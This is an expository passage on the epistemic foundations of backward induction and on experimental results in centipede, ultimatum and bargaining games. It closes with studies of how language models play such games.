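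A smaller game shows why the instructions at unreached points matter. *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (Samet, 1993) discusses an example that Aumann had used. Alice can end the game with 2 for each player, or let Bob choose between 3 each and 1 each. Suppose Bob's strategy is to choose 1 each, and Alice knows this, so she ends the game. Bob never moves, so neither player has done anything irrational, and all of this can be common knowledge. Yet backward induction gives them 3 each. Aumann's theorem excludes this case because Bob's instruction would be a mistake if his turn came.

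Samet thinks this solution is incomplete. Bob's instruction means "if I had to move, I would give us 1 each", but Aumann's model simply assigns Bob a strategy in each state instead of constructing that conditional from its "if" and "then" clauses. The model therefore cannot describe how Bob would think if his turn came.

Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that Aumann had assumed more than he needed. In their version, a different player makes each decision. Each player has to be rational and know that all later players are rational, that those players know the same about the players after them, and so on. Nobody needs to know whether earlier players are rational. They also proved that no weaker condition of this kind guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves. So if the condition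 fails in the centipede game, either Ann is irrational or she does not know whether everyone will act rationally later.

Their result partly answers the objection about Bob's surprise. An unexpected pass is evidence about how Ann chose earlier, and the induction depends only on how she will choose next. But Bob may reasonably treat her earlier choice as a clue to her next one, especially if the same person moves both times.

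### A proof that uses only the moves reached

In 1998 Aumann tried to avoid the problem of unreached moves by requiring players to be rational only at the moves they reach. A player is rational at such a move if, when choosing, they do not know of a choice that would give them more. Aumann proved that if this kind of rationality is common knowledge at the start of the centipede game, Ann stops at once.

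The proof considers every state in which the assumption holds and finds the latest move that play reaches in any of them. Suppose this is move 3:

1. Play must stop at move 3, because it never reaches move 4.
2. The players know this from the start. Rationality is common knowledge, so they know they are in one of the states where play goes no further.
3. In a state where play reaches move 3, Bob must have passed at move 2.
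4. Bob knew when he passed that Ann would stop at move 3 and that he would get 3. He also knew that he could get 4 by stopping.
5. Bob was therefore irrational at a move he actually reached, which contradicts the assumption.

The latest move cannot be move 2 either, because Ann would have passed at move 1 knowing that she would get 1 instead of 2. It cannot be move 4, because Bob would stop there, so Ann would have passed at move 3 knowing that she would get 3 instead of 4. The latest move must therefore be move 1.

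This proof works from a later move to the one before it, as backward induction does, but it does not depend on what a player would do after a move that nobody makes. Aumann therefore thought it avoided the objection. But the proof relies on special features of the centipede game. It would not work for Alice and Bob, since Alice does better by ending the game if she knows that Bob would choose badly.

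The timing of the players' knowledge also matters. Aumann gives a three-move example in which Bob plans to pass at move 2 and cannot tell two states apart before the game. In the first, Ann passes at move 1 and stops at move 3. In the second, she stops at once but would have passed at move 3. Bob's plan is a mistake in the first state but would be a good one in the second if his turn came, so he does not know at the start that it is a mistake. If Ann passes, however, he learns that he is in the first state and should stop. Aumann shows that if players are judged only by what they know at the start, play can reach move 3 even though their rationality is common knowledge.

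### Being certain and wrong

Aumann's proofs use knowledge in the strict sense, so nobody can know something false. If Bob knows that Ann will stop, she stops. In ordinary life, someone can be completely certain of something and be wrong.

Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1997 that this makes other outcomes possible. He replaced common knowledge with common certainty at the start of the game. Each player assigns probability 1 to the others being rational, to the others being certain of this, and so on. Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, illustrates the result with a three-move centipede game. His example also works with the four moves above, since Bob would stop at move 4. It has two possible kinds of Ann and two of Bob:

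| Player | Belief before the game | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious Ann** | Bob will stop at move 2 with probability 4/5 | Stop at once and get 2, since passing is worth 1.6 |
| **Bold Ann** | Bob will stop at move 2 with probability 3/5 | Pass, which is worth 2.2, and then stop at move 3 |
| **Prepared Bob** | Ann is equally likely to be cautious or bold | Stop at move 2, since an Ann who has passed must be bold and will stop at move 3 |
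| **Unprepared Bob** | Ann is certainly cautious and will stop at once | Pass at move 2 |

If Ann passes, the unprepared Bob no longer knows what to expect from her. Suppose he then thinks she is equally likely to stop or pass at move 3. Passing is worth 4.5 to him on average and stopping is worth 4, so he passes.

Both kinds of Ann think they face one of these two Bobs, and both kinds of Bob think they face one of these two Anns. Each of the four follows the best plan given their beliefs. So everyone is certain at the start that the other player is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Yet if a bold Ann meets an unprepared Bob, both pass and Ann stops at move 3. They get 4 and 3, which is better for both than the 2 and 1 from backward induction.

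Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, builds a similar example and notes that common belief in rationality does not guarantee even a Nash equilibrium outcome. Here Bob would have gained by stopping at move 2, but he passed because he was wrong about what Ann would do after surprising him.

Ben-Porath's result still rules out some outcomes. Asheim explains that one can find the outcomes it allows by deleting dominated strategies from the table. The first round deletes every strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Later rounds delete only strategies that are always worse than some other strategy, pure or mixed. In the four-move game, the first round removes Bob's plan never to stop, since stopping at move 4 is never worse and sometimes better. The next round removes Ann's plan never to stop. She would do better to stop at once with probability 1/4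 and otherwise wait until move 3, which gives her 1.25 instead of 1 if Bob stops at move 2, and 3.5 instead of 3 if he plans to stop at move 4. No remaining plan is always worse than an alternative, so the game can end at move 1, 2 or 3 but cannot reach move 4.

### Two meanings of "if Bob had to move"

Robert Stalnaker argued that players may not reach the backward-induction outcome even if rationality at every decision point is common knowledge in the strict sense, which rules out mistaken certainty. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a round table of game theorists and philosophers at a 1998 conference, where Aumann stated his theorem and Stalnaker stated one with the opposite conclusion.

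The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with an example that Halpern developed. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. They get 2 each if Ann stops at move 1, 1 each if Bob stops at move 2, 0 each if Ann stops at move 3, and 3 each if nobody stops. Under backward induction, both players should continue at every move.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann stops at once, Bob would have stopped at move 2, and Ann would have passed at move 3. Ann is right to stop, because she would get only 1 if she let Bob move. The question is whether Bob's plan is rational.

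Aumann judges Bob's plan to stop at move 2 by what Bob actually knows. Bob knows that Ann would pass at move 3, so he knows that passing at move 2 would give him 3 and stopping only 1. His plan is therefore irrational.

Stalnaker judges Bob's choice to stop by what Bob would believe if Ann had passed. Her pass would surprise him, and he might no longer be sure that she would pass again at move 3. If she stopped there, he would get 0. Unsure of her next move, Bob would not know that passing was better, so stopping would not be irrational.

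The two theorems are compatible because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "Bob would be rational if he had to move" differently. Aumann judges every move by the same state of knowledge, while Stalnaker lets the players' knowledge change from one point in the tree to another.

Stalnaker's interpretation seems closer to what Ann needs to know. When she decides whether to pass, she should consider how Bob will choose after seeing her pass, which depends on his beliefs at that point. However, Stalnaker's example shows only that Bob may lose confidence in Ann, not that he has any particular reason to. Ann gets 3 by passing at move 3 and 0 by stopping, and if Bob still trusted her to see this, he would pass too. The example therefore shows that common knowledge of rationality does not force players to follow backward induction, but it does not show that they should depart from it.

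Binmore had argued for years that Aumann's claim was false, but in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) he argued that a suitable interpretation of "knowledge" could justify it.

Samet's paper models players' hypothetical thoughts by specifying, for each player and each possible event, what the player thinks they would know if the event happened. Samet describes a state by what the players actually do and derives their strategies from what they think they would do at other points. Common knowledge that the players act rationally is then compatible with the path of any Nash equilibrium, because the players can imagine anything about the points they do not reach.

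Samet's proof that players follow the backward-induction path relies on a chain of hypotheses. In the centipede game, Ann thinks that if she passed, Bob would choose rationally. She also thinks that if she passed, Bob would think that if he passed, she would choose rationally, and so on to the end of the game. Samet also proved that players who satisfy this condition must think that if play ever left the backward-induction path, somebody would have acted irrationally. Ann must therefore think that if she passed, Bob would recognise her pass as irrational but still expect everyone to be rational from then on.

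### Rules for handling a surprise

Backward induction therefore needs a rule about how players revise their beliefs. One such rule is belief in future rationality, which Andrés Perea studied in 2014. According to *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), players who follow this rule expect rational behaviour in the rest of the game even after irrational moves. They treat every decision point as the start of a new game.

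This rules out the unprepared Bob. Whatever he thinks of Ann's pass at move 1, he has to believe that she will stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Ann expects this and stops at once. Asheim reaches the same result by requiring each player to believe, in every subgame, that the other chooses rationally there. His theorem also requires each player to dismiss completely the possibility that the other lacks this belief. If players only gave that possibility probability zero at the start, an unexpected move could make them consider it again, and play might not follow backward induction.

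Belief in future rationality avoids the contradiction that Bicchieri and Reny found, because it does not require past moves to have been rational. Bob can be sure that Ann has just made a mistake and that she will not make another. This may be reasonable after one unexpected pass, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it is less convincing when surprises are frequent or follow a pattern. In a game of 100 moves, a player whose opponent has passed 25 times in a row would still have to be certain that the opponent will stop at the next opportunity.

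In 2002, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi proposed a different rule, strong belief in rationality. Under this rule, a player keeps believing that the other is rational as long as some rational strategy could explain what the other has done. When several explanations are possible, the player chooses one that credits the other with as much strategic sophistication as the evidence allows.

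If Ann passes at move 1 of the centipede game, Bob can still believe that she is rational, because she may have hoped that he would pass at move 2. He can also suppose that she thinks he is rational and so expects him to stop at move 4. She would then stop at move 3, so Bob stops at move 2. Ann can work this out, and she stops at move 1. On this reasoning, Bob takes an unexpected pass as a sign that Ann misjudged him, so he does not expect her to pass again.

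Strong belief leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information without ties, but the players' plans off the path can differ. Suppose Ann and Bob play another four-move game with these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 2 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at move 4** | 0 | 4 |
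| **Nobody stops** | 5 | 3 |

Under backward induction, both players stop at every move. If Ann passes at move 1 and Bob believes only that she will choose rationally from then on, he expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2 and gets 2.

If Ann passes at move 1 and gives up a certain 3, a Bob with strong belief in rationality looks for a rational explanation. She can get more than 3 only if nobody stops, so he concludes that she intends to pass again at move 3. He would therefore pass at move 2 and plan to stop at move 4, which would give him 4. Ann can foresee this, so she takes 3 at once instead of trying for 5. The game ends at move 1 under either rule, so someone who saw only this outcome could not tell which rule Bob would have followed.

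The argument from strong belief is the forward induction of Kohlberg and Mertens, and it too is weaker if Bob thinks slips are common.

### Rosenthal's doubtful players

Rosenthal did not think players should be certain of one another's rationality. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure payment and letting an anonymous but very sensible stranger decide. The stranger could either give them a million dollars and receive 1 dollar, or leave both of them with nothing. A rational stranger would take the dollar, so anyone certain of the stranger's rationality should refuse any sure payment below a million. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would have accepted less.

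Rosenthal concluded that players should treat other people's later moves much as they treat chance, estimating the probability of each move and then working backwards through the tree. His players are unsure how the others will choose, even if they know exactly what the others want, because the others might make a mistake, decide that a full analysis is not worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational.

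To show how such doubts can grow, he supposed that everyone expects a player to make the better of two choices with probability

0.5 + 0.4*D*,

or with certainty if this comes to more than 1. *D* is the difference between the two choices' expected payoffs. A player is therefore almost as likely to make the worse choice as the better one when the difference is small, and rarely makes a costly mistake.

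With Aumann's payoffs, Bob gains 1 by stopping at move 4, so he stops there with probability 0.9. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping. If she passes, she expects

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3.

The advantage of stopping has fallen to 0.7, so she stops with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78.

At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he passes, Ann stops with probability 0.78 and he gets 3. If she passes too, he reaches move 4, which is worth 5.9 to him, allowing for his own possible mistake there. Passing at move 2 is therefore worth about 3.64 to him, and he stops with probability 0.64. At move 1, passing is worth about 2.01 to Ann, slightly more than the 2 she would get by stopping, so even with only four moves she does better by passing than by following backward induction and stopping.

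In longer games, the same calculation gives:

| Moves left, including this one | Advantage of stopping | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| 6 | −1.04 | 0.08 |
| 7 or more | −2.03 or lower | 0 |

A 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the last move slightly reduces the expected loss from passing at the move before. That makes a pass there more likely, which makes passing more attractive one move earlier. In a game of 100 moves, the players pass with certainty until move 95. Rosenthal argued that similar doubts could keep most of the newcomers out of the chain store's market.

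Rosenthal's players learn nothing from a surprising move, because they estimate the probability of each later move from the payoffs alone. Bob's forecast for move 3 would be the same whether Ann's earlier pass looked sensible or foolish. Rosenthal asked whether a player should ignore evidence that the other is not following any equilibrium strategy. He thought the answer depended on facts about the players that are not in the game tree, and he offered no general rule.

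He also conceded that it might be hard to believe that players use this particular formula, or that they all know the others use it. He claimed only that doubts would build up in a similar way if players expected the chance of a mistake to depend strongly enough on how much payoff it would lose, and if this was common knowledge.

The size of the doubt at the last move matters, however. If the formula used 0.5 instead of 0.4, Bob would be certain to stop at the last move. Ann would then have no doubt about him at the move before, so she would be certain to stop too. The same would hold at every earlier move, so Ann would stop at once however long the game was. Keeping the 0.4 and raising all the payoffs by a quarter would have the same effect.

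## How people and language models play sequential games

Rosenthal expected people to pass in the centipede game because they doubt one another's reasoning, but he did not run the game as an experiment. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran it at Caltech around 1990. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes their game, which starts with one pot of 40 cents and another of 10 cents. On each turn, a player can take the larger pot, ending the game and leaving the smaller one to the other player, or pass, doubling both pots. The game also ends after four passes, with \$6.40 for the first player and \$1.60 for the second. Under backward induction, the first player takes the 40 cents at once.

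The 138 subjects were students at two colleges, who played for cash over a computer network and met each opponent only once. One subject took the money at every opportunity, and nine passed at the last move, where passing halves a player's own payoff. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of the 662 games ended at the first move. In 23, nobody took the money. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that 7 per cent of first movers took the money immediately in the four-move game, 1 per cent in a six-move game and 15 per cent in a game with higher stakes. Later games in a session tended to end sooner.

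### Three explanations

People might depart from the subgame-perfect equilibrium for at least three reasons:

1. The stated payoffs leave out something they care about, such as fairness, generosity or revenge.
2. They look only a few moves ahead.
3. They can solve the game but doubt that the other player will.

All three can lead to passing in the centipede game, so the game is a poor way to tell them apart. Other tasks leave less room for some of the explanations:

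| Task | Fairness or anger | Short look-ahead | Doubt about the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede with a growing pot | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Centipede with a fixed pot, split equally at the start | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Answering a final offer | Possible | No | No |
| Bargaining with a computer known to play the equilibrium | Unlikely | Possible | No |
| Race to 100 for a single prize | Unlikely | Possible | No |

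Someone who answers a final offer has no later moves to predict. Kaminski solved the race by backward induction. Its winning strategy works however the opponent plays, so a player who knows it doesn't need to consider the opponent's reasoning.

### Final offers

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Forty-two students in Cologne, in 21 pairs, divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Seven proposers offered half, and the average offer was about 37 per cent of the sum. When the same students played again a week later, the average offer fell to about 32 per cent, and the responders rejected roughly a quarter of the offers.

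A responder who rejects a positive offer gives up money for certain, so neither short look-ahead nor doubt can explain the rejection. Generous offers are harder to interpret, because even a selfish proposer may make them. Suppose responders always accept 5 marks out of 10 but accept 2 marks only half the time. A proposer then earns 5 marks by offering 5, but only 4 on average by offering 2. Offering half is subgame-perfect once the payoffs include the responders' dislike of low offers.

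The Cologne students were fairly typical. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites an average offer of 40 per cent across 37 ultimatum studies. But when Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for about a day's wages or more, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders turned down only one offer, although many were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders turned down offers of more than half. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and cooperated more in making a living. An analyst therefore can't correct the payoffs by adding the same taste for fairness in every society.

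Responders' anger also depends partly on who made the offer. In an experiment Sally Blount published in 1995, responders demanded about \$2.90 on average when they thought a self-interested person had divided \$10, and about \$1.20 when they thought a chance device had divided it. The final shares are the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on the shares cannot explain the difference.

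### Bargaining over several rounds

When bargaining can last more than one round, the players also need to look ahead. Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon published an experiment in 2002 in which two players could exchange up to three offers. They had \$5 to divide in the first round, \$2.50 in the second and \$1.25 in the third. The earlier calculation for three rounds, with a discount factor of 1/2, gives a subgame-perfect first offer of about \$1.25.

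The subjects offered other people \$2.11 on average. They offered \$1.84 to computers that they knew would play the subgame-perfect strategy, and \$1.22 to such computers after a lesson in backward induction. Facing a computer removed the reason to doubt how the opponent would play and most reasons for generosity. That closed only about a third of the 86-cent gap between offers to people and the equilibrium offer, and the lesson closed the rest. Short look-ahead therefore seems to have mattered more than doubt and generosity combined, although the lesson may also have shown subjects which answer the experimenters considered correct.

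Johnson and colleagues also recorded what the subjects looked at. The screen hid the amount available in each round behind a box, which opened only while the mouse pointer was on it. Someone using backward induction would start with the third round. The untrained subjects concentrated on the first round and sometimes made an offer without opening the later boxes.

In *A Backward Induction Experiment*, also from 2002, Ken Binmore and colleagues accepted that people might care about each other's payoffs and asked whether people with such preferences reason backwards. Backward induction has two parts that can be tested without knowing these preferences. First, people should play a subgame the same way whether it stands alone or follows earlier moves. Second, replacing a subgame with the payoffs that people expect from it should not change how they play the rest of the game.

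To test both conditions, the experimenters compared two-round bargaining with one-round games in which a rejection led to fixed payments. They found systematic violations of both. Allowing for a concern for fair shares is therefore not enough to make backward induction fit the results. Anger could still explain some violations of the first condition, because a player who has just refused an insulting offer may bargain differently from one who starts afresh.

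### Centipedes with a fixed pot

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, explained passing the way Kreps and Wilson had explained price wars. If players think there is a small chance their opponent is an altruist who always passes, a selfish player has a reason to pass early and take the money later. The model fitted their data with about 5 per cent altruists and some allowance for mistakes.

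Mark Fey joined them for a second experiment, *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, which tested this explanation. The two pots were equal at the start, and each pass moved money from one to the other without adding any. Passing therefore gains nothing for altruists who care about the total, and players who want equal shares should take the money at once. Yet more than half of the games went beyond the first move. The players then took the money increasingly often, and all the games ended early.

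The experimenters replaced the explanation based on altruists with a model called quantal response equilibrium. It develops Rosenthal's idea that players make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more, and expect the same of each other. A player may then pass in the hope that the opponent will err. According to Engineering & Science, the model fitted both experiments. Because it combines imperfect choice with justified doubt about the other player, its success does not show how much each contributes.

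Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, replicated the original result, although play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster over ten rounds than in the original experiment. It moved faster still when the stakes were higher or when the player who did not take got nothing. Both changes give a player who passes more to lose if the opponent takes next.

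### Chess players

Expert chess players should be good at looking ahead and should expect the same of one another. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play a six-move centipede game. If the first player ended the game on the first move, that player got \$4 and the second got \$1. If both passed on every move, the first got \$256 and the second \$64. Of the first movers, 69 per cent ended the game immediately, including every Grandmaster (the highest title in chess).

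In the laboratory, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students were about ten times as likely to take immediately when they faced chess players as when they faced other students. Chess players were less likely to take immediately when they faced students. The payoffs and the players' own abilities were the same in both cases, so the players' expectations about their opponents seem to explain the change.

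In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment at two American tournaments with 206 players and the same payoffs. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers took on the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Nearly 45 per cent of the games reached the fifth move. First movers who passed on the first move earned \$44.85 on average, compared with the \$4 they would have got by taking.

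The two studies remain hard to reconcile. Subjects in the second study also played other games with the same partner, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because those who played the centipede game first took at once in only 1.9 per cent of games. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating at tournaments, where some agree in advance to draw a game or share the prize money. Expectations might sustain either pattern, since a player should take now if they expect other experts to take at the next move, and pass if they expect them to pass.

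Expectations cannot explain passing at the last move, however. A player who passed there gave up \$64 for certain, but 37 per cent of those who reached that move still passed. They may have wanted to reward a partner who had passed several times.

### Races to 100

Levitt and colleagues also had their chess players race to exactly 100 for a prize of \$10. When players could add 1 to 9 each turn, the second player could always win by reaching 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57.3 per cent of pairs, a player reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. When they could add 1 to 10, as in Kaminski's version, the first player could win by starting with 1, but only 12.6 per cent of the pairs solved the game at that point.

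The mistakes suggest that the players looked only a short way ahead. In the second version, about three quarters of the players who could still solve the game at 89 did so. At 78, which requires one more step of backward induction, only about one in five did. The players were chess players, many of them masters, and they had no reason to miss the winning number out of generosity or doubt about their opponents.

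But skill in the race did not predict behaviour in the centipede. The fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race took the money at only 17 per cent of their opportunities in the centipede, and never at the first move. Players who failed to solve either race until the end also passed at high rates. Short look-ahead is a real limitation, but it does not explain why the best reasoners in this group passed.

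Students can learn to solve such races. Levitt and colleagues cite an experiment by Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexandr Vostroknutov, whose subjects switched from reasoning forwards to reasoning backwards as they gained experience. The chess players also learned from playing an easier race first. Nearly 30 per cent of pairs who had done so solved the harder race by 12, its second winning number, about twice the rate of those who had not.

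### What practice changes

Practice has a slower effect in long games, where a player's best choice depends on what others have learned. In a 1986 study by Selten and Rolf Stoecker, 35 subjects each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times, against changing opponents. Most first learned to cooperate, and later also learned to defect shortly before the end. In the second half of the session, their planned defection moved roughly two rounds earlier. A player who expects the other to defect in round 9 has a reason to defect in round 8, so the players were learning backward induction one step at a time.

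Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments, some of which had seemed to show cooperation rising with experience and others falling, and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. They found a common pattern behind both results. Subjects come to use strategies that cooperate up to some round, as long as the other player does, and then defect. With experience, the first defection moves earlier, but cooperation in the opening round can still rise for a while as more people adopt such strategies.

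People also cooperated more at the start when the game was longer or when cooperation was more rewarding relative to the risk. Backward induction predicts that both players will defect from the beginning in every version. It predicts the direction in which behaviour changes with practice better than it predicts how people will play after any realistic amount of practice.

In a chain-store experiment by Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin (1994), each store faced eight potential newcomers in turn. Some stores had payoffs that made fighting profitable, and the newcomers could not see which ones. With experience, the other stores usually fought the early newcomers and usually gave in near the end. This pattern broadly matches Kreps and Wilson's reputation model. The experiment does not test Selten's original game, in which everyone knows that the store would rather give in than fight.

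### Comparing the explanations directly

Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games in which rival explanations predict different choices. In some the total pot grew with each pass, in others it stayed the same or shrank, and in a few it did both. Their 151 subjects in Bilbao chose when they would stop in each game, without learning what anyone else had done until the end. The experimenters then paid them for three randomly chosen games, and subjects earned €17.50 on average.

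In most of the games, only about 10 per cent of the subjects took at the first opportunity. Two models explained most of the other choices, quantal response equilibrium for some subjects and level-*k* thinking for others. In level-*k* thinking, a level-1 player responds to someone who chooses at random, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

Level-*k* thinking can produce a lot of passing even though each player chooses the best response to what they expect the other to do. Consider a six-move game that starts with pots of 40 and 10, which double after each pass. The first player can take at move 1, 3 or 5, or never. If the second player is equally likely to take at move 2, 4 or 6, or never, these options have expected payoffs of 40, 125, 345 and 745. A level-1 first player therefore never takes. A second player who expects this will take at move 6. A first player who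 expects that will take at move 5, and a second player who expects that will take at move 4. Reaching the equilibrium at move 1 requires several more steps of reasoning than most people seem to use.

Models based on altruism or a dislike of inequality explained very little in these 16 games. The experimenters could have detected strong preferences of this kind, but those they estimated were almost indistinguishable from selfishness. They asked people for complete plans instead of letting them respond to each move. They found no sign that this changed behaviour, but Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who compared three ways of collecting choices in six centipede games, describe distortions from asking for complete plans as widely documented. People who plan in advance may also not feel the gratitude they would feel after a partner actually passed.

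Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed centipede experiments from 1992 to 2016 and reached the opposite conclusion, that concern for others was the most powerful explanation for cooperation. Many of those experiments used a growing pot, where passing increases the total. In fixed-pot and zero-sum games, people also depart from equilibrium, even though generosity gives them no reason to. But short look-ahead and doubt cannot explain why people reject final offers or pass at the last move of a centipede. No single explanation therefore works for every game. Predicting behaviour requires knowing what the players can gain for each other, how many steps the solution takes, and how much experience they have had.

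### Language models

Language models play these games in very different ways. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at every decision point of two six-move centipede games. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 after each pass, and whoever takes gets three quarters of it. If both players always pass, they get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other. The subgame-perfect strategy in both versions is to take at every move.

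GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B came close to the equilibrium, taking almost every time at most decision points. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version that ends with an equal split, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third move on. Matching the equilibrium is weak evidence that a model understands the game, since GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had success rates below 23 per cent on a test of the rules. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that work through the tree before answering.

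The researchers asked models either to choose as a participant or to predict a participant's choice as an expert. This difference in wording usually mattered less than which model they asked. Describing how much the player cares about other people's payoffs had a clearer effect, and more generous descriptions generally led to less taking. These descriptions, based on people who had played the same games (164 in one version and 162 in the other), brought the models closer to human behaviour. Even so, in the version that ends with nothing, tossing a coin at each move would have matched human behaviour better than six of the eight models did.

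Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where backward induction again predicts constant defection. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. The models' results varied much more:

| Model | Cooperation in earlier rounds | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost always in round 1, then declining | 57% |
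| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% throughout | Below 3% |

GPT-5 Nano is closest to the equilibrium, but a model that ignored the future altogether would also defect every time. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change suggests that it takes account of the last round but does not reason backward from it to earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates even when doing so cannot benefit it later. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may not be applying backward induction.

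A known ending had a stronger effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a repeated game about military conflict. Every observed game with a fixed number of rounds ended in conflict. The game's story and rules both differed from Affonso's, so the comparison does not show which of them changed the models' behaviour.

Irrelevant features of the wording can also shift the results. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the models' average first offer in an ultimatum game was 43 tokens with English instructions and 38 with Punjabi ones, and the acceptance rate was 93 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Punjabi. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models rejected more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The researchers note that the models may have learned this pattern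 from descriptions of human experiments in their training data.

Assigning a language model an attitude does not reliably make it play accordingly. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) simulated 2,700 ultimatum games with assigned attitudes such as "greedy" and "selfless". In a follow-up with four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, proposers assigned the selfless role did not consistently keep as little as the role implied. One model's acceptance rate fell to 30 per cent in some role combinations with a selfless proposer.

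In games with a single winner, generosity can't explain a model's mistakes either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested leading models in two-player games with perfect information that were small enough for a computer to solve exactly, and found the models unreliable even in simple games.

In games with hidden information, sequential equilibrium also requires each action to be optimal given the player's beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three small models in five games, including simple forms of poker and liar's dice. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and then, separately, for its beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The models chose a best response to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for random choices.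 The mismatch may come partly from the wording, because the two questions described the opponent differently.
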